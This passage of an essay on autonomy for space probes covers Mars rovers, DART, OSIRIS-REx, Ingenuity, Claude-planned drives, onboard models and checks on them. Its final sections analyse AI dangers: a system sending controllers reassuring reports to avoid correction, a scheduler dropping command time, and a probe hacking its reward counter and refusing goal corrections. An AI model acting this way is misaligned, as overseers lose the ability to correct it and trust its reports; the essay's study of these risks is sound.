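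AutoNav coped well with at least one place that was harsher than its earlier routes. In 2023 Perseverance reached a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak, and the team sent the rover through because going round would have taken weeks. An engineer who worked on the software says in Mars Daily's *Autonomous systems help NASA's Perseverance do more science on Mars* that the rocks were much denser than anything the rover had met before. He had previously thought the obstacles in some tests on Earth were excessive.

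The steep rim of Jezero Crater caused more difficulty. Between September 2024 and December 2025, the rover climbed fractured slopes there and slipped more than usual (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026). In this case people changed the design conditions. *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026) reports that, after thousands of simulations, they raised the permitted tilt to 24 degrees and reduced the required clearance under the rover's body to 20 centimetres. They also gave the software tables of likely wheel slip and changed how it braked near rocks.

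Before a rover can safely change a limit that restricts it in this way, somebody has to find out why the original engineers chose the limit and how much margin they left. The team could also experiment on simulated rovers, which can roll over without ending the mission.

Verma describes another improvement that nobody had planned when the rover landed. Perseverance used to need help from Earth to correct its estimate of its position after a long drive. It can now find its own position by comparing pictures from the ground with pictures from orbit. To run the comparison quickly, engineers repurposed a processor that the rover carried for communicating with a helicopter. The processor has no special protection against radiation, which can corrupt its memory, so they also wrote software to handle these errors.

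### DART and an asteroid of unknown shape

In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across, to see whether the impact would change its orbit around a larger asteroid, Didymos. From far away the two asteroids looked like a single point of light, and nobody knew what shape Dimorphos was.

DART's software guided it for about the last four hours of its flight because controllers on Earth could not have steered it accurately enough to hit such a small target. A signal took less than 40 seconds to reach Earth, but DART was moving at about six kilometres per second, so it would have travelled some 450 kilometres while a picture went to Earth and a command came back.

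The software looked for patches of light against the dark sky and calculated the centre of each one. In one direction across the picture, the formula is

centre = Σ(position × brightness) / Σ(brightness)

If three neighbouring pixels at positions 10, 11 and 12 have brightnesses of 1, 3 and 4, the centre of brightness is (10 + 33 + 48)/8, or about 11.4. The software first used Didymos to aim. When Dimorphos appeared as a separate patch in roughly the last hour, the software switched its target to Dimorphos, calculated how far the spacecraft would miss and fired the thrusters to correct the error.

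Stahl writes that DART's algorithm made its own decisions and did not merely follow prewritten rules for small adjustments. Those decisions were narrow, however. The designers did not know the shape of Dimorphos, but they knew it would reflect sunlight, and they could simulate approaches to asteroids of many shapes before launch. During the flight they practised by having the software observe the moon Europa as it emerged from behind Jupiter.

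The mission was also easier because DART did not have to survive its arrival. It needed no plan for operating on the surface, so the success of its guidance is weak evidence of how a lander would cope there.

### Boulders on Bennu

NASA sent the OSIRIS-REx spacecraft to collect material from the asteroid Bennu. Before it arrived, telescope measurements of how quickly Bennu's surface warmed and cooled had suggested fine gravel. The mission's planners expected to find a clear area about 50 metres wide. But when the spacecraft reached Bennu in December 2018, its pictures showed boulders almost everywhere and no clear area that large.

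The spacecraft could measure its distance from the ground with a laser, but guidance based on those measurements was not accurate enough to steer it into a small gap between boulders. The team switched to a backup method called Natural Feature Tracking. People made a catalogue of landmarks from pictures of the asteroid, and during its descent the spacecraft compared its camera images with the catalogue to work out where it was. The team also gave the spacecraft a map of hazards. If it predicted that it would touch a dangerous spot, it would back away before contact.

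The OSIRIS-REx team chose a site on the asteroid Bennu only about 16 metres wide and had the spacecraft rehearse most of the descent twice. In October 2020, nearly two years after arrival, the spacecraft descended to the surface without help, because a signal took about 18 minutes to reach Earth. Specialised software guided the descent, but people had reworked its task because the asteroid was rougher than they expected.

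Another surprise came at contact, when the surface offered almost no resistance and the sampling arm sank about half a metre into it. No one on Earth could have responded in time. The spacecraft escaped because its engineers had programmed it to fire its thrusters and leave a few seconds after touching down. Like safe mode, the manoeuvre worked in a situation that nobody had fully anticipated. Leaving was the right response whether the ground was firm or soft, so the spacecraft could escape without having to determine why the surface had given way.

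The arm had also collected so much material that stones held a flap open, and some of the sample drifted away. The software was not programmed to treat this as a fault. People saw the particles in pictures, cancelled a planned measurement that would have lost more of the sample, and stored it early.

### Ingenuity's last flight

The helicopter Ingenuity travelled to Mars with Perseverance. NASA planned up to five test flights, but Ingenuity made 72. Because radio delay made it impossible to pilot the helicopter from Earth, its software controlled each flight along a route that people had chosen.

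Ingenuity estimated its speed by photographing the ground and following small features, such as pebbles, from one picture to the next. When a helicopter moves sideways over flat ground, a simple version of the calculation is

speed = height × change in angle / time between pictures

If a pebble directly below appears to shift by 0.01 radians in a tenth of a second while the helicopter is 10 metres up, the helicopter is moving at about one metre per second. If the camera images contain nothing to track, the helicopter cannot calculate its speed this way. Other sensors can estimate motion for a while, but their errors build up.

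Ingenuity's designers had assumed flat ground with plenty of visible texture, like the area where the mission began. By January 2024 the helicopter had reached steep ripples of nearly featureless sand. It landed early on its 71st flight, and its operators planned a short vertical hop to locate it. During the descent, the navigation software probably had too few features to follow. Investigators concluded that Ingenuity most likely hit a slope while moving sideways, and that the impact broke its rotor blades. They had little data, so the exact sequence remains uncertain.

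An earlier failure ended much better. In 2022, the sensor that measured Ingenuity's tilt before take-off stopped working. The helicopter was safe on the ground, so engineers had time to write a correction that used measurements from another sensor. The same team had no time to correct Ingenuity's later failure, which unfolded within seconds.

A general AI on board might not have saved Ingenuity either. It would have had to recognise the failure and respond safely almost immediately, using a camera that showed only smooth sand. A sensor that measured speed without relying on visible features might have been more useful. People had more time to think before the flight, and their general intelligence did not stop them from approving it.

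Having time to work on a problem doesn't guarantee a solution. In 2009 the rover Spirit became stuck in soft soil. Engineers understood the problem reasonably well and spent months trying to free the rover, practising with a similar one in a sandbox on Earth, but Spirit's wheels could not get it out and NASA eventually gave up. Buntz (2026), in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*, says this experience helped make later route planning more cautious.

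### What people on Earth contribute

The surprises look rather different when one asks how long the craft could wait:

| Surprise | Time available | What solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent's deadlock | Days, because the spacecraft was healthy | People found the cause and designed another test |
| Bennu's boulders | Nearly two years | People chose a smaller site and changed the guidance |
| Bennu's soft surface | Seconds | A manoeuvre that engineers had already programmed |
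| Ingenuity's broken tilt sensor | Weeks, while it stayed on the ground | People sent new software |
| Ingenuity's featureless sand | Seconds | Nothing |
| Spirit's soft soil | Months | Nothing that people tried |

Whenever a craft needed a new idea and got one, the idea came from Earth. Of the graded responses to novelty described earlier, the software could sometimes manage detection, but it was mostly people who understood the surprise and adapted to it. This is the main reason to be cautious about the successes of specialised AI. A Mars rover is one part of a system that also includes hundreds of people with general intelligence.

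Mission teams also protect the software from many surprises. Stahl points out that agencies scout landing zones in advance, sometimes with a separate mission, and that rovers mostly keep to well-lit, easy ground. Controllers also sketch much of a rover's route as a series of points, though engineers used the general-purpose model Claude to propose the points for two drives in December 2025. AutoNav's record might look much worse if the rover had landed at a random spot on Mars and had to find its own way.

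Supporters of specialised AI can reasonably answer that people do this work because they are available, not because it always requires general intelligence. Cost gives agencies a good reason to automate more of it. By Stahl's account, NASA's science directorate spent $2.4 billion on operating missions during the 2010s. Software has already taken over most of Perseverance's steering and the detailed timing of its day, both of which once seemed to need people. If engineers keep automating bounded tasks one at a time, the part left for people may become quite small.

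However, people had done these tasks for years and understood them very well. The On Board Planner's engineers had hundreds of real Martian plans to test it on. Nobody will have such a collection for the first lander on Europa, let alone for a probe at another star. The remaining tasks are also likely to be harder to automate, since they include deciding what an unfamiliar observation means and whether a safety limit still makes sense.

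Human successes at Bennu and on Mars do not show that a single general intelligence on board would have done equally well, because the people had simulators, spare equipment, specialists in many subjects and, usually, plenty of time. A probe that could reason like a good engineer but could not test its ideas might confidently make a bad change. Deep Space 1's engineers understood the deadlock, but its managers still refused to send a correction that the team had tested only briefly.

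No flown mission has compared these possibilities directly, because none has had to survive and work permanently beyond the reach of help. On Mars, the closest regular equivalent is solar conjunction, a period of about two weeks every two years when the Sun disrupts radio contact. Chien mentions it as the only time Perseverance's controllers went back to fixed schedules. They may have done so because the rover has little to do in those weeks, but this means the On Board Planner's excellent record comes from periods when people could step in.

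Even the most distant working spacecraft depends on engineers on Earth. In November 2023, Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, began sending unreadable data from beyond the planets. Engineers sent commands to examine its memory, found that a chip had failed and moved the affected code to other parts of the memory. Readable data returned in April 2024. Each exchange of messages took about 45 hours, which was short enough for the engineers to try an idea, see what happened and try another.

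## Whether a general-purpose model can do the job on board

Probes depend on people on Earth partly because, until recently, no machine matched their breadth of knowledge. Large language models and related systems now have much of that breadth. Engineers can adapt one to a specific task by giving it instructions and examples, or by training it a little further. A broadly trained system can therefore do a specialised job, so the choice between a specialist and a generalist is less sharp than when Chien spoke in 2019. Putting such a model on the probe is harder, because the craft has to carry and power it, and engineers have to be confident in what it will do.

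### The drives that Claude planned

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned with Claude, which the company Anthropic makes. A rover follows a series of waypoints, places where it takes up a new set of instructions, and human drivers usually put them no more than 100 metres apart. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describe how the work went:

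1. Engineers gave Claude data and lessons from years of driving the rover.
2. Claude analysed pictures from a camera in orbit around Mars, along with slopes from elevation maps. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features.
3. It joined ten-metre segments into a path, revised the waypoints and wrote the commands in the rover's own programming language.
4. Engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin," a software replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the readings by which a craft reports its condition.
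5. The rover's drivers reviewed the plan and made minor changes.
6. Controllers sent the plan to Mars, where AutoNav steered the rover around obstacles between the waypoints.

JPL's and Anthropic's accounts differ slightly. JPL says Claude used the same images and data as human planners and made the route without their input. But Anthropic mentions ground-level images that Claude had not seen. These images showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the drivers divided the route more finely there.

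Claude did all of this on Earth. The rover received only a finished plan, as it would have from a human driver, so the drives did not test whether a rover could carry such a model. They are also weak evidence of Claude's reliability. If each drive had only a 25 per cent chance of success, both would succeed about one time in sixteen. The replica, the drivers and AutoNav could also each have caught a mistake.

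The drives are better evidence that a broad model can do specialised work. JPL's engineers did not have to train a new route planner, because a model that people also use to write emails could do the job once it had the right background. According to Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, the engineers estimate that this will halve their route-planning time. However, the background came from years of driving on Mars, and a model planning the first drive on Europa would have nothing similar.

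### A model on a spacecraft

AstroForge, an American company that hopes to mine asteroids, plans to put a model called Solo on board a spacecraft (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). Solo is a transformer, the type of neural network used in most large language models. It would decide what the spacecraft should do, and conventional flight software, which always responds to the same input in the same way, would operate the hardware.

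AstroForge wants to try Solo first on DeepSpace-2, a craft of about 200 kg meant to meet and photograph a near-Earth asteroid. Solo would run in *shadow mode*, receiving the craft's data and making decisions but having no control. A second mission, Autonomy-1, would follow in early 2027. The company says that Autonomy-1 will do everything after it separates from its rocket "without a single command from the ground."

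DeepSpace-2 does not appear to have flown yet. Gialich, in *We Built the Spacecraft*, gave its launch date as the fourth quarter of 2026, but it is due to share a rocket with IM-3, a Moon lander that NASA's *Moon Base* lists for early 2027. In mid-November, Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026) still described that launch as a future target, and Zacks' *LUNR Q3 Earnings Call Highlights Growth and 2027 Outlook* reports that the lander's makers are aiming for March or April. If both schedules hold, Autonomy-1 could leave before the DeepSpace-2 trial has produced any results. DeepSpace-2's makers launched two earlier spacecraft, in 2023 and 2025, and both failed to complete their missions.

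A shadow trial is a cheap and safe way to find obvious mistakes, but it cannot show how a model would perform in control of the spacecraft. Suppose Solo's decisions match the conventional system's 99 per cent of the time. The chance that all of 500 independent decisions would match is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent. Some of the differences might be improvements. But the spacecraft never acts on Solo's decisions during the trial, so engineers don't find out where they would have led, or whether Solo could recover from its own errors.

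A successful flight would not necessarily be strong evidence of general intelligence. A transformer trained only to operate spacecraft would be specialised AI, however long it worked alone, and visiting one asteroid may not require a broad range of abilities.

### Broad and narrow training in robots

Robots on Earth offer a more direct test of whether making a system more general makes it less skilled. Roboticists call the program that turns sensor readings into movements a *policy*. They can train a policy on one task alone, or train it on many tasks and then *fine-tune* it, which means training it a little more on the task they want done.

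Goldfeder and colleagues' warning about negative transfer suggests that the single-task policy should do better. Kim, Pertsch and colleagues found some support for this in *OpenVLA* (2024). Their model had seven billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns, and they trained it on about 970,000 robot demonstrations. They then fine-tuned it for new robot arms and compared it with policies trained from scratch on each set of tasks. On narrow tasks with a single instruction, such as putting a carrot in a bowl, the policies trained from scratch did as well or better. The broad model did better when there were several objects and the robot had to follow the wording of the instruction. It was also the only method to succeed at least half the time on every task.

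A larger comparison in 2025 favoured broad training more clearly. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, from the Toyota Research Institute, compared policies trained on only one task with policies trained on almost 1,700 hours of robot data and then fine-tuned. The comparison included 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The people running the real trials did not know which policy was in control. The broadly trained policies were more successful overall and coped better when conditions changed. In demanding settings, they could learn a new task with a fifth to a third of the usual data.

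Robot experiments with few trials can easily mislead. If a policy's true success rate is 80 per cent, its observed rate over ten trials will often be 60 or 100 per cent. Over 50 trials, it will usually fall between about 69 and 91 per cent. Two equally good policies can therefore look very different after ten trials each.

In *π0.5* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence had wheeled robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. The company trained versions of the robots' control policy on different numbers of homes. The version trained on about 100 homes did almost as well as one that had also trained in the test homes.

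These results weaken one argument for specialised AI. The earlier break-even example assumed that a generalist would do worse than a specialist in familiar conditions. If broad training followed by fine-tuning removes that disadvantage, the specialist's remaining advantages are that it weighs less, uses less power and is easier to check.

But the settings in these experiments were only modestly unfamiliar. A kitchen that is new to a robot still has a sink, cupboards and dishes, so it is mostly a new arrangement of known things. None of the experiments included anything like the conductive frost on Europa. The success rates are also far below the roughly 99.5 per cent per task that the earlier 20-task mission needed. At 90 per cent per task, a probe would complete all 20 only about one time in eight.

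### The weight of a brain-scale computer

*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* estimates what a probe would weigh if its computer matched the human brain. Hein and Baxter assume that simulating a brain takes 10²⁰ calculations a second and about 100 megawatts of power, and that computers will improve greatly by 2050:

| Part of the probe | Assumption | Mass in tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second per kilogram | 40 |
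| Solar cells | 1 kilowatt of power per kilogram | 100 |
| Radiators | 1 kilowatt of heat per kilogram | 100 |
| Other parts | Half the mass of the computer | 20 |
| Total | | 260 |

Dividing 10²⁰ by 2.5 × 10¹⁵ gives a computer mass of 40,000 kg. Nearly all the power the computer uses becomes heat. A spacecraft has no air or water to carry that heat away and can lose it only by radiating it into space from large surfaces, so the radiators are heavy.

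The power estimate looks reasonable given present hardware. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the low precision that neural networks can use, and draws up to 700 watts. Reaching 10²⁰ calculations a second would take 100,000 of them, which would draw up to 70 megawatts. The mass estimate is much further from what present hardware can achieve. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so the 12,500 servers required would weigh about 1,600 tonnes, about 40 times as much as the computer in the table.

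The first assumption matters far more than the hardware, because nobody knows how much computing general intelligence requires. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ calculations a second would be enough, given the right software. If he is right, every number in the table shrinks by a factor of 100,000, and the 260 tonnes become 2.6 kg. The 260-tonne estimate applies only if a machine has to simulate a brain to gain general intelligence, so it can't show that general intelligence is too heavy to carry.

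Existing models give a firmer starting point, whether or not they are close to AGI. An eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts and can run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. By Hein and Baxter's ratios, a server near the Earth would need only 10 kg of solar cells and 10 kg of radiators. That would be a small load for Daedalus, but Gialich says DeepSpace-2's design will eventually carry at most 50 kg of payload.

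Solar power becomes scarcer farther from the Sun. Jupiter is about 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth, so sunlight there is about 27 times (5.2²) weaker. The same server would need about 270 kg of solar cells there. Europa Clipper's large solar arrays will supply only about 700 watts at Jupiter, less than a tenth of what the server uses.

Smaller models are easier to run on a probe. Kim, Pertsch and colleagues ran their robot model on a single graphics card, a type that can draw 450 watts, and it produced about six actions a second. Perseverance's generator supplied only about 110 watts when the rover landed, but a probe could run the model briefly from a battery. Ten minutes at 450 watts uses 75 watt-hours, which the generator would produce in about 40 minutes. This would suit a lander that has to identify an unfamiliar frost once a week, but not a helicopter that must correct its flight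 many times a second.

### Computers that can survive in space

Radiation would make chips like these risky to fly, so spacecraft usually rely on older, slower processors that can withstand it. SciTechDaily's *NASA's New AI Processor Is 500x Faster Than Current Space Computers* (2026) describes a palm-sized replacement. NASA and its partner Microchip designed it to be up to 100 times as powerful as current spaceflight computers, and early tests suggest it is about 500 times as powerful. JPL began testing it for radiation, heat and shock in February 2026, and NASA has not yet certified it for flight.

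This big improvement still falls well short of what Hein and Baxter's argument depends on. They put spacecraft computers at about 100 million instructions per second per kilogram and expected 15 trillion by 2050, a 150,000-fold increase. If the new processor weighs about as much as the old ones, it provides a 500-fold gain, and a further 300-fold gain is needed. Performance per kilogram would have to double about every three years until 2050. That pace is not absurd, since Perseverance's processor belongs to a family that appeared in 2001, and a 500-fold gain in 25 years is slightly faster than the pace required.

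However, they base the computer's mass on a supercomputer on Earth, even though they note that spacecraft processors lag behind those on Earth by a factor of about 100. If that lag persisted until 2050, the computer would weigh 4,000 tonnes instead of 40, almost nine times as much as Daedalus's whole payload.

Engineers could instead fly ordinary chips and correct their errors, as Perseverance's team did with its repurposed processor. One method is to run three copies of a program and accept any answer that at least two agree on. If radiation spoils 1 per cent of answers independently, the chance that it spoils at least two of the three is

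3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about one in 3,300. The arrangement takes three times the computing, and it helps only with random damage. Three copies of the same model will usually share the same mistaken belief about a frost.

Power supply also limits when a brain-scale computer could run. Hein and Baxter would switch theirs off between the stars, where solar cells produce nothing, and run it as close to the destination star as heat allows. Even a probe with human-level AI would therefore depend on specialised software for most of its life. That software would have to steer the craft and deal with faults for 50 years or more, then wake the larger system.

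### Checking a general model before launch

Even if a model is small enough to carry and good enough at its job, engineers might be unable to show that it is safe. They can inspect AutoNav's intermediate steps by comparing its map with the real ground and checking that its chosen path stays within the permitted tilt. A large neural network's reasoning is spread over billions of parameters, and nobody can yet interpret most of it reliably.

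Engineers can test such a model without understanding it, but the number of trials they need grows quickly as the acceptable risk falls. If a probe makes 10,000 decisions, any of which could destroy it, and planners want a 99 per cent chance that it survives them all, the risk for each decision must be about one in a million. When a model completes *n* independent trials without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*, so they would need about three million trials without a failure.

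Running three million simulated trials may be easier than making the simulation resemble the destination. If each trial took a minute, 100 computers could finish in three weeks. A general model might respond sensibly to conductive frost even if nobody had thought of it, and this ability would be the main reason for sending one. But engineers would learn almost nothing about how the model handles frost from trials that didn't include it.

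Engineers could get some evidence of how a model handles the unexpected by asking a separate team to invent surprises and keep them secret until the test. If the model handled 95 out of 100, engineers would have more reason to trust it than if they had only tested it in familiar conditions. But people base the surprises they invent on things they already know about, and a probe at Europa could encounter something outside that knowledge. The model's training data may also cover many of the same things, which would make the test easier than the mission.

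A general model fine-tuned to run a lander still has abilities outside that job, and some of its unwanted responses may appear only in situations the tests missed. Freezing the model before launch helps, but it still has too many possible responses to list.

### Simple code that limits a general model

One way round this is to stop trying to prove that the model is safe and prove something about a much simpler program that controls what it may do. Lui Sha, a computer scientist, set out a version of this idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), which describes the *Simplex architecture*. It has three parts:

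- A complex controller performs well, but engineers can't fully check it.
- A simple controller performs less well, but engineers have checked it thoroughly and know that it can keep the machine safe from a certain range of conditions.
- A switch lets the complex controller act only while the machine stays within that range. Otherwise it hands control to the simple one.

Safe mode could be the simple controller on a spacecraft. Suppose the Europa lander's battery holds 300 watt-hours and safe mode needs 250 to keep the electronics warm until the next sunrise. If a general model proposes an hour of drilling at 100 watts, the switch calculates that only 200 watt-hours would remain and blocks the drilling. If the model proposes 20 minutes instead, about 267 watt-hours would remain, so the switch allows it. The switch's decision does not depend on the model's reasons for drilling, and an engineer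 can check its arithmetic completely.

The Claude-planned drives had a similar structure, with human drivers as an extra check. AstroForge's design for Solo also places conventional software between the model and the hardware. A layered design would fit the ECSS standard better than a general model alone, because the simple controller would leave the craft in a configuration engineers could determine in advance.

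The layered design's guarantee covers only the quantities that the switch measures. Suppose the model proposes warming the cable joint to remove the frost. The battery has enough energy and the joint will stay below its maximum temperature, so the switch permits the heating. The frost melts, and the water runs farther into the cable and causes a worse short circuit. Because the switch has no rule about frost, the layered design is only as safe as the model in this case.

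The limits can also block the right action. Perseverance's team could raise the permitted tilt when the rover needed it, but a distant probe would have no team to do this. An onboard model might correctly determine that the craft must tilt beyond its limit to escape danger. If the switch always enforces the limit, the probe is lost, but if the model can change the limit, the switch no longer protects the craft from the model's mistakes. Designers could allow a small, fixed amount of extra tilt in an emergency, but they would have to choose that amount before launch too.

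A general model can still do a great deal within fixed limits. It could decide which rock to examine, propose a hypothesis about an odd reading and choose a test that uses little energy. Ellery and others want general intelligence for these jobs, many of which involve only movements and measurements that engineers have already approved. Repairs are harder to keep within those limits, since a craft in trouble may have no approved action that helps.

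For missions within the solar system, the model may not need to be on board. Most of the time it takes to recover from safe mode is presumably spent on human work rather than signal travel. A large model on Earth could help engineers find the fault and draft a response much sooner, and it could use a whole data centre without adding mass to the lander. If the frost would disable the lander in ten hours, that might be fast enough, provided that people would approve the commands quickly, which Deep Space 1's managers were unwilling to do.

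## Which AI dangers depend on generality

A general-purpose model on a probe needs limits partly because it has abilities its job doesn't require. Specialised software has far fewer such abilities, which reduces some dangers. Other dangers arise just as easily in a machine that can do only one thing, and in at least one case broader abilities might help.

### What a specialised machine cannot do

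Many of the worst fears about AI involve a system that deceives its operators or takes control of money, computers or weapons. Both require a good deal of knowledge. To deceive a mission controller deliberately, a system must represent what the controller believes and work out which message would change that belief. To take over computers on Earth, it must know how they work and have some way to reach them. AEGIS, which picks rocks for Curiosity's laser, can do neither. Its only output is a direction in which to point the laser, so a bug could make it aim at the wrong place but could not make it deliberately deceive a controller.

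In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, explains the difference in terms of what people can predict. Nobody can foresee a top chess program's moves, but it only plays chess, so its scope and general behaviour are predictable. With a general-purpose model, these can be unpredictable too. GPT-4's developers trained it to produce text, and it acquired abilities they had neither predicted nor intended.

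Aguirre thinks the gravest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He would make the developers of such systems strictly liable, so they would have to pay for any harm even if nobody could show they had been careless. A system that clearly lacked one of the three properties could qualify for ordinary, fault-based liability. One of his examples is a self-driving car, which is autonomous but specialised. A Mars rover is much the same, but a Founder or an Ambassador might well have all three properties.

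He also proposes a legal cap on how fast an AI system may run, starting at 10²⁰ calculations a second. Hein and Baxter assumed the same speed for a brain-scale computer, so their Philosopher would operate at the limit. But Aguirre estimates that a language model needs only about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ calculations a second to process text as fast as people do, so a very general system could run far below the cap. He accepts that such limits are imprecise, because computing speed only roughly indicates ability, and ability only roughly indicates risk.

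In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether advanced AI has to be a general agent. He describes a world of AI services, including services that develop new ones. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Together the services could do everything a superintelligent machine could, without any single machine pursuing open-ended goals.

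Drexler also distinguishes a system's knowledge from its task, and in his view a system with broad knowledge can still have a safe, limited task. His example is a translation program, which works better with broad knowledge of the world but still only turns one text into another. A Europa lander could likewise carry a model with wide knowledge of chemistry and wiring and use it only to suggest what an unfamiliar frost might be.

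The limits matter because of what researchers call instrumental goals, which are useful steps towards almost any final goal. If a lander's software must photograph as many rocks as possible, it will do better with more power, a longer life and no interruptions. It could therefore favour actions that stop people from switching it off. Drexler argues that not all goals lead to this behaviour. A lander that has to photograph one rock before sunset gains little from operating after that.

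However, a bounded result is not quite enough. Software that maximises the probability that it has a good photograph might take the same picture thousands of times to raise that probability from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. A limit on time and energy would prevent this, so the definition of a service should cover resources as well as results.

### Six dangers compared

Breadth and autonomy contribute to different dangers:

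| Danger | Does it need breadth? | Does it need autonomy? | How a specialised probe might cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error outside design conditions | No, and breadth may help prevent it | No, but autonomy leaves people less chance to step in | A rover treats deep dust as firm ground |
| Badly specified goal | No, but breadth adds ways to meet the goal wrongly | No, but autonomy lets the mistake run longer | A program that seeks bright objects keeps choosing debris from the landing |
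| Misuse | No, but breadth adds kinds of misuse | No | Somebody adapts asteroid guidance to hit a satellite |
| Uncontrolled replication | No, though it needs many specialised skills | Yes | Factories keep copying themselves after people tell them to stop |
| Resistance to correction | Only in its complex forms, such as deception | Yes | A scheduler stops making time to receive commands |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Possibly not | No | It would not, unless it redesigned its own software |

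Misuse requires only software that does its job well, because a person supplies the goal. Someone with a suitable spacecraft could use DART's guidance method to hit a satellite. Drexler includes help for "bad actors" among the risks of AI services, so he does not treat bounded tasks as harmless. A general model widens the range of possible misuse, since one system might assist with hacking, fraud and chemistry, and its user would need less skill in each.

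### A pedestrian away from the crossing

An error outside the design conditions needs no breadth at all, as a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, showed. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's software was specialised AI. It could drive only on routes that Uber had mapped in advance, at up to 45 miles per hour. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

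- The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle.
- Over the next few seconds it changed the classification repeatedly, between vehicle, bicycle and "other," its label for unknown objects. Each change made it disregard where she had been before. It therefore predicted either that she would stay still or that she would travel along the next lane.
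- With 1.2 seconds left, it recognised that she was in the car's path. It then held back from braking for one second, a delay that Uber had built in because it was worried about false alarms.
- With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if hard braking could no longer prevent a collision.
- The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before it hit the woman.

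The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." The software could sometimes predict that a person would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

The car had detected her about 74 metres and 3.9 seconds before impact, early enough to stop. Even with the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, the car needed roughly 42 metres. In the terms DARPA's researchers use for novelty, the software detected something but failed to characterise it. Its default of treating unknown objects as stationary then made things worse. A lander that treated every unrecognised frost as harmless would have a similar problem.

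Chien had used this same situation, a pedestrian stepping out where there is no crossing, to show why driving is harder than spaceflight. Every driver knows that pedestrians do this. A situation can therefore fall outside the design conditions simply because the designers omitted it, even when it is easy to foresee.

The software was only part of the cause. The NTSB blamed the crash mainly on the human operator, who was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing safety risks poorly and supervising operators weakly. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, a simple backup, without fully replacing it.

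The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the force of the impact. A person who sees someone pushing a bicycle across a road expects her to keep walking, whatever the traffic rules are, and AI with a broader understanding of people might have expected this too. Designers who choose specialised AI because it cannot scheme may therefore accept a higher risk of such errors. That may be a reasonable choice for an uncrewed probe, where an error usually means losing only the mission, but it would be a much worse one for a Founder that looks after people.

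### Bad goals and missed commands

A simple scheduling program with no drive to survive could resist correction solely because its goal was badly specified. Suppose a rover has ten free hours a day and earns one point for each hour of observation. Listening for commands takes an hour and earns nothing. A schedule with ten hours of observation scores 10, and one with nine hours of observation and an hour of listening scores 9. The program will choose the first schedule every day, and controllers will lose contact with the rover, even though nothing in the program refers to controllers or to being switched off.

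Engineers can prevent this quite easily by making the listening hour compulsory or adding a timer like the one that can send Parker into safe mode. They know where to put the safeguard because a specialised scheduler has only a few ways to lose contact. A general system with the same goal might find others. It could predict that controllers would cancel its plan if they knew about it, and send them a reassuring report. Deceiving them this way requires a model of what people believe and how they react, which a specialised scheduler lacks, so specialisation offers real protection against this form of resistance.

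### Probes that rewrite their own goals

The problem is harder with the Philosopher. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* notes that a Gödel machine could rewrite even its utility function, which adds up its rewards and so defines its goals. Hein and Baxter count this as an advantage, since the probe could adapt its aims to whatever it found. But they also say that safety is an open question for self-improving AI, and ask how anyone could be sure that a machine able to change its utility function would not act harmfully. Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019), an article about their paper, raises the possibility that such a probe could endanger its mission or, in the long run, its creators.

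A Gödel machine has some protection against changes to its goal because it evaluates each proposed rewrite by the goal it has at the time. For example, a machine whose goal is to collect ice samples might be expected to collect 100 with its present software, but only five after a rewrite that replaced this goal with keeping the battery full. It would therefore reject the rewrite.

This works only if the goal refers to the ice itself. In practice, the reward might be a number in the computer's memory that rises whenever a sensor registers a sample. A rewrite that set this number to its maximum would then earn more reward than any amount of drilling, and it might be one of the easier improvements to prove. The probe would stop drilling while its records showed perfect success.

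The same rule protects mistaken goals. If scientists learned that the drilling was contaminating an underground lake, they might send the probe a new goal that called for less drilling. Their correction would score as badly under the old goal as the battery rewrite did. A probe that judged the new goal by the old one would have a reason to refuse the correction, unless its designers had made obeying such messages part of the original goal or prevented it from rewriting the command system.

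This danger doesn't strictly require general intelligence. A specialised program that could edit its own reward counter would have the same flaw. Ordinary flight software avoids it because engineers don't let the software change its objectives. Generality increases the danger because a more general machine can discover more rewrites and act on them in more ways.

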